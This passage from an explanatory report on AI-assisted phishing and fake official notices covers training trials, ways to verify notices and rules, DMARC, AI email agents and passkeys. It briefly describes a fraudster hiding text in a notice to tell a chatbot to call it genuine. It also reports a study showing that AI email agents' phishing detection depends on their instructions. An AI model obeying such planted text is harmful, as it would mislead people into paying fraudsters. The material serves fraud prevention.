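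In a smaller test, most models detected more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose. Someone who shows a doubtful notice to a chatbot is therefore better off asking whether it could be a fraud, though one of the models, Mistral Large, also flagged many legitimate emails when asked directly.

### Details that convince and details that raise suspicion

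In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails about their own jobs. Participants gave their employer, job title and duties, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o used varying amounts of this information to write eight emails for each person.

Participants knew the emails were simulated and saw them in a survey rather than an inbox. Their answers show what they said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

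When an email mentioned only the employer, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it included all the details, that rose to 43.0%, and the average rating for how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100. Participants said they would open links much more often than people at TU Braunschweig actually clicked, but the emails and the people were different, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how stated intentions translate into clicks.

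Personal details also affected what participants who wouldn't open the link would do with the email. As the details increased, the share who would report it fell from 37% to 28%, and the share who would delete it, which protects the recipient but doesn't warn anyone else, rose from 14% to 20%.

Participants' explanations suggest that details make an email more convincing when they fit the recipient's job. One person rejected an email because it mentioned lesson plans and "I don't do lesson plans". The wrong channel was an even clearer warning sign. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, and people said a real request of that kind would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. Comments about the requested action, such as checking a password, were also mostly negative, while those about gifts and other benefits were mostly positive.

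Participants were most likely to say they would open the link when the email mentioned the coworker (47.3%). But all of those emails also contained the other details, so Francia and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the coworker's name.

In Germany, the employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3%, compared with more than 12% of those with less. The importance of fit may explain this odd result, since Czybik and colleagues found that their models tended to paraphrase and lose specific details when given more material. Francia's participants had supplied accurate details themselves, whereas a criminal would have to find them.

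### What training changed

UC San Diego Health also tested embedded training, which appears when an employee clicks on a simulated phishing email. It randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups saw either a page of text or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email they had clicked.

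Across the ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a small but probably real effect. The relative reduction was largest for the stolen password email, where training cut the click rate from 3.4% to about 1.1%. For the false vacation policy email, the rate was 31.0% without training and about 30.8% with it.

The organisation's compulsory annual security course showed no clear benefit either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. But Ho and colleagues had no comparison group that had never taken the course, so they couldn't measure any lasting benefit that all employees shared.

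The effect was probably small partly because employees hardly looked at the training. They left more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't, while each additional completed session with the text pages was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. The training may not have caused either difference, because employees chose whether to finish, and only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions.

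Earlier trials were also discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. In a later study by some of the same researchers, training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for future failures.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

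The training page was supposed to lower that chance. The researchers suggest that a click with no bad consequences may embolden people. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking.

The effect seemed to depend on the page's design. Pages that urged employees to report suspicious emails, or that explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, largely eliminated the increase. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly larger. But each campaign had its own email and page, so the comparison rests on at most 17 pages and is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

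### The case for training

The 1.7-point improvement is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who never clicked and so never saw a training page. If only a third of the group had seen one, and only they benefited, their improvement would be about five points. An employer still gets only the average benefit for its money, but this calculation suggests that better delivery could help more than better content.

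Supporters can also argue that clicks are the wrong measure. In Hydari and colleagues' records, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 people would produce 56 reports, and one early report can let the IT department remove the message from every inbox. Staff at UC San Diego Health could report emails in several ways, but the researchers didn't study reporting, so their trial can't rule out this benefit.

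However, none of these studies showed that training makes staff report faster. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised later reporting by only about 0.8 points. Critics can add that tests and training take staff time and can cause stress, and that an attacker may need only one person to click.

The evidence supports a modest role for training. Employers should keep it short, teach staff to report doubtful notices and look up policy changes in the personnel system, and rely on technical controls to limit the damage from clicks. They shouldn't expect more sessions of the same kind to solve the problem, because Ho and colleagues found no further benefit from completing several sessions or spending more time on them.

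### How to run a test

An employer should first decide what the test is for. To find out which fake notices are most dangerous, it can send different ones to randomly chosen groups of staff on the same days. To find out whether training works, it needs to send the same fake notices to trained and untrained groups.

Comparing click rates before and after training isn't enough, because some messages deceive more people than others. Suppose an employer sent the vacation notice in January, trained everyone, and sent the Outlook warning in December. At UC San Diego Health's click rates, clicks would fall from about 31% to 2% even if the training did nothing. Comparing trained staff with an untrained control group that gets the same messages removes this problem, and the control group can take the training after the test.

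Test messages should resemble notices that staff could really receive, and at least one should cite an invented rule, because a test that uses only password warnings would make most organisations look safe. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of monthly tests, no participant saw the same template twice and the emails arrived at random times in the month, which made the tests harder to predict.

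| Measure | How to calculate it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | People who clicked, divided by people who received the email | How tempting the lure is |
| Credential rate | People who submitted login details, divided by people who received the email | How many accounts an attacker might have gained |
| Report rate | People who reported the email, divided by people who received it | How many warnings the organisation would get |
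| Time to first report | Minutes from the first delivery to the first report | How long an attack could run unnoticed |

Click rates alone can greatly exaggerate the danger. In Hydari and colleagues' records, the overall click rate was 12.5%, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, only 3.0% of recipients entered them. The test page should record that someone submitted a password but not store the password.

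A larger group is more likely to include someone who reports the email at once, so employers should compare the time to first report only between groups of similar size. They should also repeat the test with several lures, because each mailing produces only one first report.

It also helps to send a genuine notice of the same kind and count how many people report it as phishing, because training that makes staff ignore real policy changes would cause its own problems.

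Software can distort all of these figures. UC San Diego Health had to discard clicks by Microsoft's automatic link scanner, and during two months of the study a filter quarantined nearly all the emails meant for part of the control group. A trial run with a few accounts can reveal such faults.

### Protecting the people in the test

Employees can't fully consent to a surprise test, so others must review it for them. At TU Braunschweig, the administration and the elected personnel council approved the exercise. The researchers reviewed every email by hand and removed four with unsuitable content. They recorded clicks anonymously so that no manager could punish anyone, though this also meant participants couldn't withdraw their data. UC San Diego Health promised that results would not affect anyone's employment.

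The German university also announced the exercise beforehand and explained it afterwards. A general announcement probably lowers the click rate, but it is fairer to staff and affects all groups equally.

After a test that uses an invented rule, the employer has to tell every recipient that the rule was not real, because someone may believe a false vacation policy without clicking the link. The employer should also avoid lures that could cause serious distress, such as a dismissal or an accusation against a named person, since a harmless policy change can test the same weakness.

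### How many employees a test needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a test needs. For a comparison of two equal groups that receive one email each, a standard formula gives the number per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected click rates without and with training. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of p₁ − p₂.

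An employer that expects 10% of untrained staff to click and wants to detect a fall to 8% needs about 3,211 employees in each group (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004).

| Click rate without training | Click rate with training | Employees per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,211 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 4,512 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,248 |
| 30% | 28.3% | 11,215 |

The third and fifth rows show an improvement of 1.7 points, the average in California. UC San Diego Health could detect this improvement with fewer people per group because it had four trained groups and sent each employee eight emails. An employer that also tests each person several times needs a statistical method that doesn't treat one person's results as independent.

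If colleagues are likely to discuss the emails, the employer can assign whole departments to training or control, but the test will then need more employees. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a department and ρ measures how similar its members' responses are. With departments of 20 and a ρ of 0.02, it rises from 3,211 to about 4,430.

A company with 400 employees can put only 200 in each group. If the click rate starts at 10%, the company could reliably detect a drop only if the rate fell to about 3% or lower, a much larger drop than any of these trials would lead it to expect. It would learn more by sending everyone the same few lures, measuring how quickly the first report arrives and checking whether the IT department acts on it.

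## Checking a notice, and issuing notices that can be checked

At UC San Diego Health, trained staff clicked on the false leave policy about as often as untrained staff. But an employee who receives such a notice can ask the personnel department whether the policy exists instead of judging whether the notice looks genuine. Likewise, a city can confirm whether it charged a fee, and a court can confirm whether it made an order. Asking takes longer than looking for warning signs, but it works just as well when the forgery is perfect.

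### The recipient's procedure

1. Stop. Don't pay, sign in, reply or stay on the phone. Write down any deadline, because the notice may be genuine.
2. Leave the links, QR codes, attachments and phone numbers in the notice alone.
3. Find the issuer's contact details independently, for example on an old bill, in a contract or in the staff directory.
4. Look up the cited rule, form or case number in an official register or, for a workplace notice, in the personnel system.
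5. Read what the rule requires and whom it covers.
6. Confirm that the issuer has the power it claims.
7. Ask the issuer whether it sent the notice, whether anything is due and how to pay. Pay only in that way.

The order matters because someone who begins with the QR code may do the rest of the checking on the fraudster's own website. ConsumerAffairs' *IRS warns cryptocurrency holders about fake compliance portal scam* (August 2026) described official-looking letters that told people to enrol in a "Digital Asset Compliance Portal" by a deadline. The IRS, the American tax agency, has no such portal. The letters' QR codes led to an imitation of its website, where victims might enter passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details. TechRepublic's *New Scam Alert* (2026) described a similar fraud that spring, in which people posing as state courts sent texts about traffic violations with QR codes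 in place of links.

*QR Code Fraud* (2024), US government advice from VSAFE, recommends typing a known web address instead of scanning a code, and phoning a known sender to confirm that a code is theirs. The FBI tells people to contact an agency through publicly available details and never through details the caller supplies. An old bill is a safer source of contact details than a web search, which could lead to a copied site such as the fake IC3 page that the False Witness scammers ran.

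People can sometimes tell that a notice is false without looking it up, because it claims a power the issuer does not have. India's Directorate of Enforcement (2025), whose stamp appeared on the Haryana couple's "arrest order", says its officers make arrests in person. An arrest by video call is therefore false, even if it comes with a reference number.

### Form 4022, a form that never existed

From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required many American companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The reports went to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Fraudsters exploited the new requirement by sending companies fake forms. In an alert that December, FinCEN (2024) listed a "Form 4022", a "Form 5102" and an "Important Compliance Notice" among the fictitious documents. Some senders posed as government bodies, such as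 a "United States Business Regulations Department". They threatened severe fines and demanded a filing fee, payable by posted cheque or online through a link or QR code.

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting* (2025) states that "FinCEN does not have a 'Form 4022' or a 'Form 5102.'" It adds that filing directly with FinCEN is free and that the supposed business regulations department does not exist. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Alerts* page repeats the warning. Neither page mentions AI, and there is no evidence that a language model helped to make the forms.

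The false form referred to a real law, however. *Fraud Alert the CTA Form 4022 Scam*, by the American law firm Husch Blackwell, explains that the form threatened civil penalties of up to $500 a day, a $10,000 fine and up to two years in prison for missing the deadline. Under the act, penalties applied only to wilful violations, so a person who forgot to file was not liable. A recipient who only checked that the act existed would not have noticed that the form misstated when the penalties applied.

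For most of 2024, throwing away a false Form 4022 was not enough, because the company that received it might still have owed FinCEN a real report. A federal court suspended the reporting duty nationwide on 3 December, two weeks before FinCEN's alert.

### Looking up a federal rule

Suppose a bakery owner in Ohio receives a letter in December 2026 demanding an ownership report and a fee under "31 CFR 1010.380". The citation refers to title 31, part 1010, section 380 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the collected rules of American federal agencies.

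The owner opens the eCFR, the code's online version, types the citation into the search box and chooses the match. This opens the text of a section called "Reports of beneficial ownership information", so the rule exists and concerns the right subject.

Next, the owner checks which companies the rule covers. In March 2025, FinCEN (2025) redefined a "reporting company" as an entity formed under foreign law that has registered to do business in a state or tribal jurisdiction. It also exempted companies created under the law of an American state. The bakery is an Ohio company, so it has nothing to report.

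The owner should also check how current the text is. The eCFR is generally up to date within two business days, and its pages show the date at the top. But the eCFR's *What is the legal status of this publication?* describes the eCFR as an informational resource and advises people doing legal research to verify the text against official sources. One of these is the Federal Register, the daily publication where agencies announce new rules. The March 2025 definition is on page 13697 of volume 90.

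This rule shows why dates matter. The March 2025 version was interim. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports. If they win, the bakery may have to report.

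The eCFR doesn't contain city ordinances, court cases or agency forms. Readers can quickly check a federal form for a control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. As FinCEN explains in the March 2025 rule, people don't have to answer a federal agency's request for information unless it displays a valid control number. The number for ownership reports is 1506-0076. A missing number is a reason to call the agency, but a fraudster can easily copy a real one.

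European Union law has a similar register, EUR-Lex. Since July 2013, the electronic edition of the Official Journal published there has been the only one with legal effect. Someone who receives a notice citing "Regulation (EU) No 910/2014" can look up that number and read the regulation, which defines electronic seals.

### Four things a lookup can show

| Result | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
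| The number does not exist | "Form 4022" | Don't use the form, but ask the agency whether a real duty lies behind it |
| The rule exists but says something else | A letter that bases an ownership fee on 49 CFR 172.101, which is about hazardous materials | Don't pay, and ask the issuer what the demand is based on |
| The rule is real but does not apply | A demand for an ownership report from the Ohio bakery | File nothing, after checking that the text is current |
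| The rule is real and applies, but the sender is false | A fraudster's invoice for a permit that the recipient has really applied for | Meet the real duty through the official channel and ignore the notice's payment instructions |

A cited section number that can't be found isn't proof of fraud. A clerk may have mistyped it, the legislature may have renumbered the section, or an honest colleague may have copied it from a chatbot. The recipient should still refuse to act on the notice until the issuer has explained the number.

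A false sender is the hardest problem to detect because the details a recipient looks up can all be genuine. In the permit fraud, the case number is often real and the ordinance may well allow the city to charge a fee, but neither shows who sent the invoice or where the money would go.

The ownership rule can produce the same result. A company formed in Canada that registers to do business in Ohio may well have to file a report, so a letter that cites 31 CFR 1010.380 could be right about the duty. But a claim that FinCEN charges a filing fee would still be false. The company should ignore the letter's link and go directly to FinCEN's filing system.

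### When fraudsters are in the register

Fraudsters can also send people to a genuine register. Money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money, must register with FinCEN, using information they supply themselves. FinCEN's 2024 alert describes scammers who registered with false details and then directed victims to the register's public search page as proof of government approval. Some posted copies of their registration in press releases or on social media, often as part of cryptocurrency investment scams.

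The search page did list these businesses, but FinCEN does not license or endorse the firms that register. A victim who typed in the correct government web address and found the firm's name could still have wrongly concluded that the firm was allowed to operate. To confirm that, a customer has to check for a state licence, which is a separate record. FinCEN found that the fraudulent firms it examined generally had no such licences and shared street addresses.

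Institutions differ in what they check before adding an entry to a register, so it is worth finding out. A court's listing of a case shows that the case exists, but an entry in a register of self-reported details may show only that someone filled in a form.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can't replace this procedure, because it has no access to a city's accounts or an employer's personnel records. It can, though, recognise a known type of fraud or find the cited rule. In the permit fraud, everything it could find would probably be true, so it might reassure an applicant who should have phoned the city.

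The chatbot may also repeat an old rule. On its page for the *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2023), FinCEN tells readers to disregard any guidance saying American companies must report their owners. The guide exists in eleven languages, and law firms and accountants also published explanations of the old duty. A model that learned from these documents, or found one in a search, could tell the Ohio baker that the report is due. The fraudster's letter would then seem to have independent support.

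The wording of the question matters too, since a chatbot may accept a false rule that the user takes for granted. A fraudster could also hide text in a notice to instruct a chatbot to call the notice genuine.

A recipient can reduce these risks by using a chatbot with web search and asking a neutral question, such as "What does 31 CFR 1010.380 require, and which companies does it cover?" The chatbot should give the title and date of the official text, which the recipient can open in the register. The recipient can also ask whether the notice could be a fraud and which of its claims the issuer could confirm. They should leave out names, account numbers and case details unless the question depends on them.

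The recipient should call the issuer whether or not the chatbot finds the notice suspicious. An unnecessary call takes a few minutes, but a recipient who relies on a chatbot's false reassurance can lose the whole payment. The phone number should come from the issuer's own site or an old bill, because a chatbot can get a phone number wrong just as it can a section number.

### The issuer's procedure

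Recipients can check a notice only if the issuer gives them something to check it against. An employer, court or city can make checking much easier.

1. Send every notice from one domain and publish that domain. If a supplier sends invoices from its own domain, as Tucson's does, publish that one as well.
2. Publish the accepted payment methods, the methods the office never uses and a number to call. The Sonoma County District Attorney put all but the first of these in one short warning about permit fees.
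3. Give every notice a reference number that the recipient can look up, and show what the recipient owes as well as the case.
4. Sign documents electronically, so that recipients can detect a changed file.
5. Leave urgent links out. Tell people to sign in the usual way, where the notice will be waiting.

Looking up a notice's reference number is only a partial check if the result doesn't show the amount owed. If a city's permit portal confirms the case number and address but not the balance, it confirms only the details that a permit fraudster copies. Publishing everyone's balance would give fraudsters more material, so the city could require a passcode or a login to the applicant's account to see the amount.

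The rule about links requires issuers to give up the convenience of sending staff a link with a deadline. Staff who regularly receive such emails from their personnel department have good reason to trust the next one that looks the same, even if a fraudster sent it. If genuine notices never contain urgent links, staff can treat any urgent link as a warning sign. This works only if every department follows the rule, even when it thinks its own message should be an exception.

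Governments in India, Singapore and the European Union already run systems that let people verify official messages.

| System | What the recipient checks | What a successful check shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's tax document numbers | The number, on the tax authority's site | The authority issued a document with that number | Genuine notices may lack a number |
| Enforcement Directorate summonses | The summons number or QR code, and a passcode | The agency issued a summons with the details shown | The QR code on a forgery can lead to a false site |
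| Singapore's gov.sg sender name | The name above a text message | The message came through the government's channel | Scammers can use messaging services outside the system |
| EU electronic seals | The seal on a file | The named body sealed the file and nobody has changed it | The seal does not survive printing or a screenshot |

### India's tax document numbers

Since October 2019, Indian income tax officers have had to put a computer-generated, 20-digit Document Identification Number (DIN) on notices, orders and letters. Anyone can check the number on the tax department's website without logging in, as TaxGuru's *How to Authenticate Notice/Order issued by Income Tax Department (ITD)* explains.

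Under the original rule, a communication without a number was invalid, with some exceptions for documents prepared by hand, according to TaxHeal's *Document Identification Number (DIN)*. This gave recipients a simple test, but it also let some taxpayers escape genuine bills. JurisHour reports that courts threw out some assessments because an officer had generated a number but had not quoted it in the required way.

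Parliament changed the law in 2026, retroactively to October 2019. A mistake in quoting the number no longer invalidates an assessment, provided the order refers to the number in some way. On 31 March, the Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Referencing by Document Identification Number (DIN)* (2026) replaced the old instructions. Officers may now put the number in a separate document or a covering email. They may also omit it in some situations, such as when they have technical difficulties, are working outside the office or don't have the taxpayer's account number.

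An officer who omits the number must state that an exception applies and get a superior's approval within 15 days. In some of these situations, including technical difficulties, the officer must also upload the notice with a number within 15 working days, so the recipient can check again later. But a fraudster can copy the sentence about the exception. The new rules protect genuine assessments from trivial mistakes, but they also make a missing number weaker evidence that a notice is fake.

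India's indirect tax authority, the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs (CBIC), has its own system for numbering communications, intended to create an audit trail and let recipients check that a communication is genuine (CBIC, 2019). It standardised the forms for its summonses, inspection notices and arrest memos, which print with the number already filled in.

Fraudsters responded by making up numbers. TaxGuru (2025) reprints an official warning from January 2025 about summonses that carried the department's logo and false DINs. A year later, Taxo's *CBIC flags fake GST notices, advises taxpayers to verify DIN* (2026) reported another warning about the same trick. Looking up an invented number exposes it, but the number makes the notice more convincing to anyone who doesn't check. Businesses also have to know which number to look for, because documents from the goods and services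 tax portal carry a different kind of reference number that is checked separately (CBIC, 2025).

These warnings don't show that the numbers have failed. There might have been more victims without the numbers, and none of the warnings includes a count of the people who ran a check.

### Summonses with a passcode

The Enforcement Directorate's summonses carry a QR code and a unique passcode. The agency's *Procedure for verification of summons* describes two ways to check a summons. The recipient can scan the code, which opens a page on the agency's website, and enter the passcode, or type the agency's web address, choose "Verify Your Summons" and enter the summons number and passcode. Both methods should display the name of the person summoned, the officer's name and title, and the date.

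Displaying these details is a sensible precaution. If a fraudster copied the number and passcode from one genuine summons onto a hundred forgeries, a website that displayed only "valid" would show that result for every one. This website would also show the original person's name, but that helps only if recipients compare the details with those on their own notice.

The check can miss real summonses. It works only once 24 hours have passed since the date of issue, not counting weekends and public holidays, so a summons issued on Friday may not appear until Monday. A recipient who checks at once could mistake a real summons for a forgery, and a fraudster could blame the delay for a missing record. Officers can also issue summonses outside the system in exceptional circumstances, and the recipient must then phone or email a named official. The recipient should get the contact details from the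 agency's website, because a forger can print any number on the summons.

The Directorate of Enforcement (2021) announced the system in a press release about fake summonses, and was still warning about fakes in October 2025. The check would probably not have helped the Haryana couple, because their callers used forged orders rather than a summons.

### Registered sender names in Singapore

Recipients have to do less under Singapore's system. Since 1 July 2024, government agencies have sent text messages under a single name, "gov.sg", instead of many separate ones (*Launch of gov.sg*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, 2024). The government worked with phone companies and bulk-message firms to stop others from using the name. The introductory text from gov.sg told people to keep it, because later messages in the same conversation would also come from the government.

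The gov.sg sender name had exceptions from the start, including the defence ministry and the police, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Most Singapore Government SMSes Will Come From gov.sg Starting July*. Recipients therefore couldn't assume that a text claiming to be official was false just because it lacked the name.

On the first day, the police used gov.sg to warn people about a scam involving fake bulk orders. More than 7,000 people received the warning with somebody else's name on it, the home affairs minister acknowledged in a reply that appears in the Leader of the Opposition's *Reasons That Wrong Recipient Names Were Sent Out* (2024). The message was genuine, but the wrong name gave careful recipients good reason to doubt it. A registered name identifies the channel but can't prevent mistakes in the message.

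The larger weakness is that the protection covers only ordinary text messages. The register of sender names did not apply to Apple's iMessages or Google Messages, which phones can show in much the same place as texts. Bernama reported that police had encountered more than 120 cases in which scammers used these services to imitate SingPost, the postal service.

On 24 November 2025, Singapore's police ordered Apple and Google to prevent the impersonation of government agencies on their services by the end of the month, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). A company that fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Securing one channel evidently gives scammers a reason to try the next, where the familiar name may help them because the government has taught people to trust it.

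### Electronic seals in the European Union

An electronic seal works like an electronic signature but belongs to an organisation instead of a person. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and the issuer uses a secret key to turn that fingerprint into the seal. The recipient's software recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key in the issuer's certificate to check it against the seal. If someone has changed even one digit in the file, the check fails.

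The EU's Official Journal must carry a "qualified" signature or seal, which meets the stricter requirements of the 2014 regulation. The EU must also publish the certificates so that the public can check them, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. *CheckLex*, from the EU's Publications Office, lets anyone upload a file from the journal and confirm that it is authentic and unchanged. An employer or tax office could seal its notices in the same way.

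This is the strongest of these checks on the file itself, because a forger can't create a valid seal in the issuer's name without the issuer's key. But the seal is data inside the file, so it is lost when someone prints the document, photographs it or pastes the text into an email. A fraudster can also add a picture of a seal to anything. Many forged notices arrive on paper or as images on WhatsApp, so the recipient has no seal to test.

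A fraudulent message can also carry a valid seal. A fraudster could attach a genuine sealed regulation to a false invoice, and CheckLex would correctly confirm the regulation. Or the fraudster could seal the invoice with another company's certificate, so the recipient has to read the name on the certificate as well as look for a tick.

A familiar signing service is even weaker evidence that a notice is genuine. Docusign's *Fraud Alert Be Cautious of Government Impersonation Scams* (2025) describes fraudsters who impersonated city governments with subject lines such as "Complete with Docusign: City Of Tampa.pdf". The documents contained QR codes that led to fake websites.

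### False verification sites

When an institution asks people to verify its notices online, fraudsters have a reason to copy the verification page. Someone forging a summons can print a QR code on it that leads to an imitation of the Enforcement Directorate's website, where any passcode brings up the same name, officer and date as the summons. A recipient who followed the official instructions for checking it would then be more convinced that the summons was real.

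There seems to be no public record of this happening with the Enforcement Directorate's page. But fraudsters have already used the necessary techniques. The CBI found forged orders on a copy of the Supreme Court's website, and the false IRS letters had QR codes that led to a copied site. Republic World (2025) reported that in November 2025, India's finance ministry was still telling people they could verify a summons through its QR code.

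Typing the agency's address avoids this trap, provided the recipient doesn't copy the address from the notice. The QR code is quicker, and without it fewer people might check at all. But people holding a forgery need the check most, and the code is the only part of the system that the forger controls. The Enforcement Directorate already offers the safer method, so it could stop printing the code.

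## Protecting email, accounts and payments

The checks described so far work only if someone carries them out. An organisation can also set up its email, sign-ins and payments so that a forged notice does little harm even if an employee believes it.

### What email authentication proves

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the "From" line, while mail servers use the other, which is usually hidden, to return messages they can't deliver. A forger can write any address in the From line, and neither SPF nor DKIM checks that line. DMARC checks that the domain in the From line matches a domain verified by SPF or DKIM.

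A receiving mail server that uses all three works roughly like this:

1. SPF: The owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server takes the domain in the hidden address and checks whether the message came from a server on that domain's list.
2. DKIM: The sending server adds a digital signature that names a domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key and uses it to verify the signature.
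3. DMARC: The receiving server compares the domains that passed with the domain in the From line. If at least one matches, the message passes.
4. If none matches, the receiving server looks up the policy published by the owner of the visible domain. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks the message as suspicious, and "reject" means that the owner considers this use of the domain invalid.

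The third step is necessary because criminals can publish an SPF list for their own domain and sign messages with its key, as Herr and Levine (2026) explain in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*.

Suppose a company owns northfield.example and has a "reject" policy. A criminal who wants to send its staff a fake leave policy can either forge the company's domain or register a similar one.

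| | Forging the company's domain | Using the criminal's own domain |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sender | hr@northfield.example | hr@northfield-hr.example |
| SPF | Passes for bulkpost.example, which the criminal owns | Passes for northfield-hr.example |
| DKIM | Passes for bulkpost.example | Passes for northfield-hr.example |
| Match with the visible domain | No | Yes |
| DMARC | Fail | Pass |
| Likely result | The receiving server refuses the message | The message arrives unless another filter stops it |

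The first message might also arrive if the policy is "none". Receiving servers don't have to follow the policy, and some genuine messages fail the checks, so a server may consider the result alongside other signals.

The company's policy has no effect on the second message, because the receiving server looks up the policy for northfield-hr.example, and the criminal wrote that policy. Microsoft reported that the "code of conduct" emails passed this way. An email from a colleague's hijacked account also passes. According to the standard, a pass does not make a message safe, and DMARC does not address similar-looking domains or false display names.

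An enforced policy still helps, because criminals must then use an address that a recipient or filter can recognise as wrong. A company usually starts with "none" and collects reports from receiving servers, which show who sends mail in its name. Some senders will be legitimate, such as a payroll supplier whose messages fail the checks because nobody set them up properly. Once the company has fixed those, it can move to "quarantine" or "reject".

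DMARC's default setting treats news.northfield.example and northfield.example as a match, so an intruder in the newsletter system could send email that appears to come from the main domain. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the version of the standard published on 20 May 2026 adds a setting that lets owners choose a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist. A city could use it to have servers reject mail from an invented "permits" subdomain.

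### AI filters and email agents

Other defences have to catch malicious messages that pass authentication. Filters can check the sender's reputation, the links and the wording. Microsoft's can also remove a delivered message from inboxes if the company later learns that it is malicious. Some organisations now let AI agents sort their email or act on it.

How well such an agent detects phishing depends heavily on its standing instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. Each model decided without human help whether to follow the links, under ten different sets of instructions. With one model, GPT-4o-mini, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% to 97%.

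The averages for all 11 models show what the cautious settings cost.

| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Genuine email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Task only, with no particular emphasis | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The first setting would make email almost unusable. An employer could easily choose the last one by accident, since it describes a helpful assistant who avoids delays.

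Litvak got much better results by telling the models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine email. But it caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails in which the attacker used the same domain for the sender and the link. A criminal who registers a domain and uses it for both can therefore pass DMARC as well as this test.

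Another reason for the low rate of false alarms is that 98.4% of the genuine emails in the sample linked to the sender's own domain. Ordinary office email often links elsewhere, for example to a shared document or a video meeting. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 genuine emails of that kind, it blocked 72.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3.8% is a problem when most email is genuine. If 10 of 1,000 emails are phishing, an agent with GPT-4o-mini's best results would block about nine of them and about 38 genuine ones, so about four in five blocked emails would be harmless.

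The study used fast, cheap models and left out the strongest ones then available, so current agents may do better. It also didn't test commercial mail filters. Employers should test an agent on their own email, count both kinds of error, and repeat the test whenever they change the model or its instructions. Litvak suggests giving agents outside information, such as the age of the sender's domain.

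It is safest to let an agent hold back a suspicious message, but not to let it approve a payment, change bank details or sign in to a linked site. That way, if the agent makes a mistake, the fraudster still has to get past a person and the payment controls.

### Why passkeys defeat a relayed sign-in page

An adversary-in-the-middle page can pass on a one-time code because the code works wherever the user types it. An ordinary approval prompt on a phone has the same weakness, because the user may approve a sign-in that the attacker started.

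A passkey uses a pair of cryptographic keys instead:

1. When the employee registers, the device creates a key pair for that website's domain. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
2. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random number.
3. The browser reads the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
4. The device signs a response that includes the random number and the page's address. The website verifies both with the public key.

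On a relayed page, the browser finds no passkey for the attacker's address. If a device signed anyway, the response would contain the wrong address and the real website would reject it. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, works the same way. The employee doesn't have to notice anything, which is a great advantage because training reduced clicks so little.

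Microsoft recommends sign-in methods without passwords, such as security keys, and recommends an authenticator app for accounts that still need a password. But codes from the app don't stop a relay attack. An employer that can't give everyone passkeys at once should start with the people who handle payments, payroll and other users' accounts.

Several weaknesses remain:

- If the website still accepts a password and a code, the attacker's page can say that the passkey isn't working and ask for those.
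- An attacker can persuade the IT help desk to reset a "lost" passkey.
- In a device code attack, the employee signs in on the real website, so the passkey works normally and the attacker's device gets access.
- Malicious software on the employee's computer can steal the session token after a genuine sign-in.

Employers can close the first gap by turning off the weaker methods, and the third by blocking device code sign-in for staff who don't need it. They have to rely partly on detection to deal with stolen tokens. Microsoft's tools, for instance, flag "impossible travel", when someone appears to use the same account from two distant places within a short time.

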